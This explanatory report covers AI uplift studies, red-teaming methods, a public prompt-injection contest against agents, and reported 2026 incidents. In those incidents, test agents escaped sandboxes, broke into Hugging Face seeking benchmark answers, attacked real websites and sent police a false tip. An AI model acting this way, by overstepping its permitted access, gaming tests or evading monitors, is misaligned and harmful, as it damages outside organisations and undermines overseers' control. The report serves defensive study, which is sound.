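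In cybersecurity, Yu and colleagues recruited 40 people for a trial of *penetration testing*, breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They matched participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one of each pair to use an AI coding tool. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical network. The AI group made more valid findings and reached more machines, although someone without AI had the highest individual score. The AI group also attacked machines outside the permitted area much more often. With only 20 people per group, the size of these effects is uncertain, and the trial covered only one network and one model.

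### A worked example with 40 people per group

Suppose Tarn recruits 80 people with basic computing skills and asks them to break into an isolated test network. Tarn randomly gives 40 of them the new model and internet access, and the other 40 only internet access. Eight people succeed without the model (20%) and 16 succeed with it (40%), so the estimated uplift is 20 percentage points.

The standard error of a difference between two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* people in each group, is:

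√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

The standard error here is √(0.2 × 0.8/40 + 0.4 × 0.6/40) = √0.01 = 0.10, or 10 points. The 95% interval is the 20-point estimate plus or minus 1.96 times this, or 0.4 to 39.6 points. That range runs from one extra success for every 250 people who used the model to about one for every two or three.

The result is reasonable evidence that the model helps people like these with this task, but weak evidence about how much. If Tarn had decided beforehand to add safeguards at an uplift of 15 points, the estimate would be above that threshold, but the interval would include values on both sides of it. The finding is also fragile, because if one fewer person had succeeded with the model, the interval would have included zero, running from about −2 to 37 points.

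Tarn can't conclude that releasing the model would double the number of successful attacks. Real criminals may be more skilled than its volunteers, real networks have defenders, and breaking in is only one part of a ransomware attack.

A larger study would narrow the interval, if the success rates stayed the same:

| People in each group | Estimated uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 points | −19 to 59 |
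| 40 | 20 points | 0 to 40 |
| 160 | 20 points | 10 to 30 |
| 640 | 20 points | 15 to 25 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many people. Small studies also miss real effects. If the true success rates were 20% and 40%, a study with 40 people per group would have about an even chance of producing an interval for the difference that excludes zero. Tarn would need about 105 people per group to raise that chance to 90%.

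This matters most when a study finds no uplift. If eight people had succeeded in each group of 40, the estimated uplift would be zero, but the interval would still run from about −18 to 18 percentage points. Tarn could not use that result to show that its model gives no meaningful help. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to run a small study and report "no significant difference", so a regulator or outside reviewer should look at the upper end of the interval first.

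### Cost, time and unrealistic attackers

Uplift studies are expensive and slow. The researchers in the laboratory trial offered each participant 156 hours of lab time, or nearly 24,000 hours in total, and paid people by the hour. *Measuring skill-based uplift* estimates that ethics review, experiments and interpretation could take weeks to months, which is a long time for a developer about to release a model. A sensible compromise is to start with benchmarks and save human studies for models that come close to a threshold.

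A study's model may be out of date by the time the study is finished. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the trial, and participants received them, so the help they got changed partway through. Using the same models throughout would have made the result easier to interpret but less like real use.

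Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who had worked on such studies and collected possible remedies. These include shared libraries of standard tasks and evaluation systems that keep track of versions. They should make repeat studies quicker because teams would not have to start from scratch, but participants would still need time to do the tasks. If an earlier study found that a model gave substantial help, a more capable successor with similar safeguards probably does too, whereas a finding of no help is poor evidence about the successor.

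The hardest objection to answer is that volunteers don't represent real attackers. Most participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates from the Boston area, working alone for four hours a day. A determined attacker could have more time, a team and a stronger motive. *Measuring skill-based uplift* concedes that a representative sample is probably impossible, and argues that studies should aim to find out how AI helps and how different kinds of people use it. That is a good reason to run them, but their results still don't show what real attackers would achieve. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their own result as a worst-case estimate.

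### Whether any law requires an uplift study

None of the four laws compared earlier explicitly requires a study with human participants. The EU AI Act comes closest, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out evaluations that reflect "the state of the art". The AI Office could argue that a provider needs a human study if its safety claim depends on how little the model helps novices. The provider could reply that Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not mention such studies, and that other tests are enough.

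In California, and in New York from January 2027, a large developer must run an uplift study if it has committed to one in its own safety framework.

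## Red-teaming safeguards and AI agents

An uplift study with the filters off shows how much an attacker could gain from a model. If that gain is worrying, the case for releasing the model depends on its safeguards, which developers test largely by asking people to defeat them. The attacker is often the user, who wants help that the model should refuse to give. Agents have added a different problem, *agent hijacking* or indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. Someone plants instructions in an email, web page or code file, and the user's agent reads them and may follow them.

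### Defining the attacker

Agencies in Britain, Japan and Singapore recommend broadly similar procedures to different readers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is for developers of the most advanced models and covers safeguards against misuse. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) sets out 15 steps for companies that develop or provide systems based on language models. The "Starter Kit" from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is for companies testing applications. IMDA (2026) calls the kit voluntary and drew on tests by more than 30 companies to write it.

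The British procedure starts with a statement of what the safeguards must prevent. A developer can take a line from its usage policy, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, and rewrite it as a requirement that safeguards stop users from carrying them out. It should also specify the attackers and its assumptions about them. Tarn, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, might require its safeguards to stop a criminal with basic programming skills, $2,000 and two weeks from getting working ransomware out of its model. If Tarn didn't specify the attacker, it would be unclear whether the safeguards had failed if a specialist succeeded after three months.

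Tarn would then list its safeguards. UK AISI distinguishes safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful help, those that keep dangerous users out, and those that keep the first two kinds effective over time. UK AISI's procedure does not cover protection against theft of the model.

Japan's institute has the red team write *risk scenarios* with the system's managers and experts in the system's field, such as doctors and pharmacists for a health service. The team then plans attacks for the scenarios in which an attack is most likely to succeed or would do the most damage. Adversarial prompts are only one of four risks in Singapore's Starter Kit, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*. The others are made-up facts, undesirable content and data disclosure, which can all happen without an attacker.

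### Testers, access and budget

The agencies differ most on who should do the testing. Japan's institute accepts a company's own staff, as long as whoever plans the attacks is independent of the manager responsible for the system. It suggests hiring outsiders when a company lacks the expertise, under a contract that protects confidential information, bans subcontracting and allows audits where necessary. UK AISI gives outsiders a bigger role and considers it important that third parties either gather the evidence or assess the developer's evidence. Both employees and contractors who hope for more work have a reason to go easy on a product.

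Singapore has tried recruiting testers for their knowledge of languages and cultures. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* describes the country's first public challenge, in late 2024, in which people from nine Asian countries tested four models for cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages. More than 80 people from 14 countries took part in a later round on data leaks, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Security specialists who speak only English would probably miss many of the failures such a group can find.

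The Japanese guide is the most detailed on how much access testers have to a system. In a *black-box* test, the testers, like most outside attackers, know nothing about the system's internal structure. In a *white-box* test they know its design, and in a *grey-box* test they know part of it. A company that rents a commercial model can generally run only black-box tests on that model, but it can give testers full access to the parts it built. UK AISI prescribes no level of access in its five steps, and accepts that a developer may withhold commercially sensitive details of its safeguards from some of the parties involved. That is reasonable, but testers who know how a filter works usually need less time to beat it, so a failed black-box attack is weaker evidence of safety than a failed white-box one.

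Japan's institute also tells companies to allocate money and staff before planning the tests. It leaves the amount to them.

### Running, grading and repairing

Testers can attack the live system or a copy. The live system has the real defences, but attacks can slow it down for customers, and a system that learns from its users may learn from the attackers. Japan's institute therefore recommends agreeing beforehand on when to stop and whom to alert if something goes wrong. It also recommends testing the whole system, because a secure model can still be part of an insecure application.

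An attack that fails once may succeed on the next try, since language models do not always give the same answer. Under the Japanese guide, testers therefore define success in advance, set how many times to repeat each attack, and log the conditions and results. They report any critical weakness immediately instead of waiting for the final report.

The manager responsible for the system then plans the repairs, and the red team tests again where necessary. If an attack worked half the time before the repair, a single failure afterwards is weak evidence that the repair worked. Five failures in a row are better evidence, because they would happen only about 3% of the time (0.5^5) if the repair had done nothing. Even then, the developer has shown only that it stopped a known attack.

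In the last step of the UK procedure, the developer writes a document arguing that its safeguards meet the requirements and will keep meeting them, with a plan to reassess them regularly. The UK AI Security Institute would like third parties to criticise this document, and sees value in publishing a version with sensitive details removed. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* offers an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

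### NIST's taxonomy and the ISO/IEC project

Red teams' results are hard to compare if the teams don't share a terminology for attacks. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is meant to provide one. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and pairs them with possible defences. When NIST finalised the previous edition in 2025, it described the taxonomy as voluntary guidelines for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI.

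The November 2026 draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* has five authors, including one from UK AISI. NIST says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds a separate index of them, so that a tester can cite an exact entry in a report. A red team could also use the index to check whether it has overlooked a class of attack, but the index doesn't show how long to spend on each class. NIST intends the taxonomy as a basis for later standards and practice guides.

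The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC is in the early stages of drafting ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, a technical specification for red-teaming any kind of AI system. It is to cover terms, risks, objectives and methods for planning and running exercises. Drafting formally began, at stage 20.00, on 15 April 2025. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for the project from the German standards body DIN, gives the same date and lists the project as an approved work item. ISO is also preparing a companion specification on the quality of text-generating systems, which builds on this one. For now, a contract or regulation that required red-teaming to the ISO standard would have no finished specification to cite.

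### A competition against 13 models

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan invited the public to hijack AI agents for a share of $40,000. UK AISI and several leading developers sponsored the contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results and has co-authors from UK AISI, CAISI and the developers. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded, including at least one against every model.

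The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent used online tools, worked on software or operated a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wants it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Participants controlled one piece of the material the agent would read. The organisers hid the models' names so that reputation would not affect which models people attacked.

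For most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the harmful action and an AI judge found that the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but it hid what it had done only about half the time, so attacks on it succeeded 8.5% of the time, the highest rate of any model. A company worried about stolen data would care about the 16% figure, since the data is gone whether or not the user finds out.

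Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, but participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. General ability did not reliably predict resistance to attack, because the correlation between attack success rates and scores on a hard science test was weak and not statistically significant.

These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which is seldom true of real attackers. But they had only one turn, so the contest did not test attackers who adapt to an agent's replies. Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and all have since had successors.

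### How attacks carry over between models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on a resistant model often worked on weaker ones. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. Participants could copy their successes from one model to another during the contest, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

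A single participant contributed a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a shared weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions.

The direction in which attacks transfer between models matters when choosing a test set, because a developer learns a lot from trying attacks that beat the most resistant model available and little from trying attacks that beat only weak ones. The researchers published 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and on none of the proprietary models. This was responsible, but a proprietary model's perfect score on them would be almost no evidence that it resists attacks. The developers received the attacks on their own models, while UK AISI and CAISI received the full set.

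A fixed test set also goes out of date. CAISI argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security tests must keep changing because real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to their targets. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

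### Why a low success rate is not safety

A safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts sounds strong, but small chances add up over repeated attempts here as they do on a benchmark. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 0.1% per attempt, 1,000 attempts give 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

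| Success rate per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A program can attempt an attack 1,000 times in an afternoon. An attacker targeting agents can also spread the attempts over many victims. One planted web page might reach thousands of agents, and the attacker may need only one of them to follow its instructions.

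The table also shows why it helps to limit attempts. If Tarn reliably closed an account after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker with one account would have a 2% chance of success at the 0.1% rate, and would need 50 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. Making it hard to open 50 accounts could therefore help as much as a better filter.

Real attempts are not fully independent. Suppose a safeguard fails 0.2% of the time on half of all tasks and never on the other half, for the same 0.1% average. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at one randomly chosen task then has a 43% chance of succeeding, instead of 63%. But attackers also learn from their failures, which raises the chance. In Gray Swan's contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

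### Whether red-teaming can show that a system is safe

Red-teaming can prove that a system has weaknesses but not that it has none. Japan's institute warns that real attackers may succeed even if every attack in an exercise failed, because a red team has limited time and resources.

Even a long run of failed attacks also gives limited statistical assurance. If Tarn's testers make 1,000 independent attempts and all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were that high, an attacker who made 1,000 similar attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. The limit holds only for attacks like the ones the testers tried, and nobody can calculate one for methods that haven't been invented.

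One reply is to measure attackers' effort instead of safety. Others can check a claim such as "Ten experts spent 40 hours each and failed" and compare it with the attacker in the original requirement. For Tarn's criminal with two weeks and basic skills, 400 expert hours would be a comfortable margin, though it would be weak evidence that the safeguards would stop an intelligence agency. The measure's weakness is that attackers share methods. If one expert finds a method after 500 hours and posts it online, the next person needs five minutes. The participant whose attacks worked on nine models shows how far one person's discovery can spread.

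Bounty programmes partly address this by paying outsiders to keep looking after the hired testers have finished. Gray Swan has organised a three-week public bounty on hijacking agent products, with Beam's developer, Reflection, and other AI companies as co-sponsors. A bounty brings in more people and ideas than a company could hire. But a bounty that turns up few attacks is reassuring only if the prizes compare well with what an attack is worth to a criminal. The $40,000 in prizes in Gray Swan's first contest came to less than $5 per successful attack.

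The most convincing response is to assume that some attacks will succeed and add safeguards that don't depend on the model. NIST's request for advice on agent security, in the Federal Register (2026), mentions "least privilege", the principle of giving a system only the permissions its task requires. An attacker can't get an agent to make a payment if the agent has no permission to make one. The request drew more than 80 substantive comments. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) collects recommendations from them, including calls for at least one layer of enforcement outside the model. Dziemian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the contest.

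Suppose Tarn's model follows 1% of planted instructions, a filter in front of it removes 90% of them, and a rule outside the model blocks 90% of harmful actions. If the layers fail independently, an attack succeeds 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), and 1,000 attempts have a 9.5% chance of at least one success. But if the filter is also a language model and misses every instruction that the main model would follow, it adds no protection, so the success rate rises to 0.1% and the chance of at least one success goes back to 63%. Red teams should therefore attack the layers together as well as separately, which UK AISI's procedure allows for.

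None of this establishes when a developer can stop testing. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI security.

### What Article 55 adds

Article 55 of the EU AI Act makes part of this work compulsory for providers of models with systemic risk. They must conduct adversarial testing and reduce the systemic risks they find, whereas they can disregard all three national guides without penalty.

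The voluntary guides are much more specific than Article 55, which leaves open how independent the testers must be, how much access and time they get, and how often an attack may succeed. Article 55 also covers only part of the agent problem. An agent that leaks a customer's contract seriously harms that customer, but a single leak is probably not a systemic risk. In addition, a company that only builds an agent on someone else's model is generally not the model's provider. Data-protection and other general laws may still apply to the company, but it has to turn to the voluntary guides for advice on how to red-team its agent.

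## Handling incidents during testing and after release

To elicit a model's full capabilities, testers may switch off its safeguards and give it tools and plenty of time, which makes the test more informative but can also make it hazardous. By 2026 some models were good enough at hacking for such tests to go badly wrong. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies say their models escaped from test environments over the summer and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes.

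### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while they were supposed to be taking a hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and they accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere. CAISI had found this kind of cheating in its own transcripts, but on a far smaller scale. Most of the agents already had the right answer but believed that the marking program also checked how they had got it. It didn't, so the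 break-in could not have improved their scores.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents in a shared internal service |
| Late May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; an internal team notices such access and the messages |
| 4–8 July | Agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI opens a security incident and rebuilds the service; agents regain internet access on the day the rebuild is finished |
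| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers and about eight weeks after one of them first reached the internet. The people who handled the July outage had not received the warning signs from May, at least not in a form that showed how serious they were. OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

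Some agents read the messages, judged the activity unethical and left without joining in. One hesitated to attack an outside company but continued after another agent posted "GO".

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and paused some of its training. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, another model involved in the incident. It also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

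OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Tests that deliberately leave the safeguards off lack that protection.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but its targets were real. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four runs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four cases occurred in tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic notified everyone affected.

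A model that knowingly attacks a real company seems more worrying than one that believes its target is a dummy. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. Anthropic calls its models' behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope, because each case involved a single copy of Claude that kept to its exercise and never tried to hide what it had done; in some cases Claude tried to stop.

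Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program the company then built to watch for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A search of recent internal tests also found several faulty set-ups that models had used, though none had led to a break-in to an outside system.

In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), about a milder but more varied group of cases. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

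In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and a Business Times report, both from October 2026, cover the case.

### The ten key practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, the main American guidance on such incidents, came out in mid-October 2026. NIST's CAISSI wrote it with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

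| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Check and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly |

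Under the first practice, developers give agents only the access their task needs, tell them the limits of the task, and write down in advance how they will respond to particular scenarios. Developers should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. OpenAI, by contrast, had tested its environment and considered it sound. The second practice includes drills, a way to score an incident's severity, outside auditors, and a channel for outsiders to report problems. Such a channel would matter most when a victim notices the problem first, as Hugging Face did.

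The agencies also warn developers not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. According to Johnson, METR's president had told Congress that month that companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because their tests produce too much data for people to read. The guidance would also have executives be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. Critics say OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research groups, including METR, as outside auditors when established security firms are available.

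The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implied limits its operator has set. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A control incident need not affect anyone outside the company. The NSA (2026) press release obscures this by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". A developer that read only the release could easily not count a case where an agent escaped its limits but was caught inside the company's own network.

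The word "uninstructed" excludes agent hijacking, because a hijacked agent is following an attacker's instructions. It also makes Anthropic's July cases harder to classify, because the testers had told Claude to attack something, though not a real company. The agencies' definition includes cases in which an agent exploits a setting that someone misconfigured, so human error alone does not exclude an event. The attacks seem better read as uninstructed, since no operator had authorised an attack on those targets.

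*AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute published technical guidance on gaps that appear when developers train and evaluate frontier models.

### What earlier guidance left out

NIST held its workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, two days after the first message appeared in OpenAI's internal service. The workshop report, IR 8621, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It lists several areas for further work: updating NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents (SP 800-61), helping model developers prepare for incidents, collecting evidence, sharing information, and settling what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for.

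Deciding who should report an incident is harder for AI than for ordinary software. If a company builds an agent on a rented model and the agent damages a customer's files, the company has the records of what happened, but perhaps only the model's developer can correct the behaviour. Each could reasonably expect the other to report the incident.

Slides from a NIST workshop describe two planned projects, one on cyberattacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction, with an emphasis on national security and public safety. The slides' examples of malfunction range from invented facts to failures in critical infrastructure. A single procedure would hardly suit both kinds of incident, since security teams have familiar methods for investigating a break-in but few for investigating a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions.

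Another presentation, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes *information sharing*, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, from *incident reporting*, a formal notice to a government body about a qualifying event. The agencies' last stage includes both.

NIST AI 800-4 covers the challenges of monitoring AI systems after deployment. It surveys unsolved problems more than it gives instructions. Monitoring after release is harder in that the developer may not see what its customers do with the model, but easier in that the normal safeguards are on.

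### Who must report, and how quickly

Practice 9 is only a request. Article 55 of the EU AI Act and the California and New York statutes impose firmer duties, as does the Code of Practice for its signatories.

| Text | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
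| Code of Practice | Providers that have signed | Serious incidents, in four groups | The same | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The supervising office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

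Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

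In California, the 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
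- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The fourth applies even if no one was hurt, but it excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. New York's definition closely follows California's.

A pending federal rule would also require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule missed its September date and was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). It would apply only to organisations that count as critical infrastructure, so it would not cover every AI developer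 or every company that an AI agent breaks into.

### The 2026 incidents under each definition

OpenAI's incident shows how much the definition matters. The key practices did not exist in July and the RAISE Act is not yet in force, so this comparison applies both in hindsight.

| | Late May: agents reach the internet from OpenAI's training runs | July: agents break into Hugging Face | July: Claude sends police a false tip |
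|---|---|---|---|
| Key practices | Control incident | Control incident | Control incident, if "significant" |
| Code of Practice | Probably not reportable | Reportable within 5 days, if the model is covered | Not reportable |
| SB 53 | Probably not reportable | Arguable; 15 days | Not reportable |
| RAISE Act | Probably not reportable | Arguable; 72 hours | Not reportable |

The break-in at Hugging Face fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI has signed the Code. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI connected the activity to its own models, a first report would have been due by 25 July. But the AI Act covers models on the EU market, and the model behind most of the activity was for internal research only. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident, which included copying private test data into a public dataset, is a better basis for a duty to report if that model was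 on the EU market at the time. A provider that had not signed the Code could have argued more easily that it had no duty to report, since nobody died and the Act's own definition of a serious incident does not list cyberattacks separately. The Commission could not have enforced either deadline in July because its powers had not yet taken effect.

California's first three categories don't apply, since the incident caused no known death or injury and nothing near a billion dollars in damage. It is less clear whether the fourth applies. The agents subverted OpenAI's controls, and although they were taking a hacking test, it did not test whether they would attack OpenAI. The company has called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which would help the state argue that the incident showed a higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that exploiting a software flaw is different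 from deceiving a developer. If the state won, the report would have been due by 4 August. New York's deadline would have been 23 July.

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, before any of these dates, so the difference between 72 hours and 15 days mattered less for this incident than the eight days before OpenAI's alert. Deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident give it no incentive to discover incidents sooner, and if its monitoring is weak, the deadline may never start. The practices on detection address this problem, but they are voluntary.

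### Near-misses and harm thresholds

The legal definitions mostly require serious harm, while the key practices also cover events in which nothing went wrong outside the company. The cases where Anthropic's models used faulty set-ups but didn't break into anything outside are at least near-misses, and it isn't clear that California or the EU would require the company to report them.

Lawmakers have a reasonable case for keeping the threshold high. "Foreseeable risk" is a vague basis for a penalty. OpenAI found that its research model tried to probe the limits of its environment more often as training went on, so a duty to report every attempt could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports. Companies might also search their transcripts less carefully if they had to report everything they found to a regulator.

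Aviation has partly solved the last problem. American pilots can report near-misses in confidence to a programme run by NASA rather than by their regulator. Near-misses can also be easier to investigate than accidents, because at least one safeguard has worked. The comparison with AI is limited because a handful of competing companies hold nearly all the evidence, and even an anonymous report may reveal which company sent it.

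A high reporting threshold is a problem when small failures lead to large ones. Agents had been reaching the internet from OpenAI's training runs for more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. A report in late May might have led a regulator to ask questions that OpenAI's managers had not asked. The regulator might equally have left it unread, since OpenAI's own staff had the information and did not act on it in time.

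A law could instead list a few events that must be reported whether or not they do damage, such as an agent gaining internet access that its developer had forbidden, or entering someone else's computer system. Such events are easier to recognise than a "foreseeable risk", and both happened in OpenAI's case. The agencies' severity scores could eventually help to draw up the list, but the agencies have left a common scale for future work. The false tip to the police would still be hard to include, because a rule broad enough to cover it would also cover every other unauthorised message an agent sends to a stranger, and most of those would do little harm.

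## Giving governments access to test a model

A government that relies on a developer's reports learns only what the developer noticed and passed on. Several governments therefore test advanced models themselves. The United States and Britain do so by agreement with the developers, often before release. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to test a model even if its developer objects.

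### The agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US government's testing centre in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency. The centre has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

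Meta had still not joined the scheme that June. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon': White House calls on Meta* that the White House was pressing the company to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others had done. According to Christoph, Meta was also the most prominent developer that had not signed the EU's Code of Practice.

Britain's arrangements are similar. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have memoranda of understanding with the UK government that include commitments to work with AISI. Google DeepMind has a research partnership with the institute that covers shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring models' written reasoning.

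These agreements cover research as well as tests of particular models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes two agreements the company announced on the same day. Microsoft and CAISI are developing methods, datasets and workflows for adversarial testing, while Microsoft and UK AISI are studying dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots behave with users in sensitive situations.

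### From access to feedback

Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, for the same reason they do this in their own capability tests. Experts from other agencies may also take part alongside CAISI's staff, and they regularly give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which matters for subjects such as nuclear weapons, where an evaluator may need secret information to judge whether a model's answer is right.

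In return, the developer gets findings that it may not have been able to produce itself. OpenAI said in a blog post, covered by CyberScoop, that its work with NIST had yielded insights into two novel vulnerabilities. But the developer decides what to do with the findings. NIST calls the resulting changes "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI has no power to delay a release.

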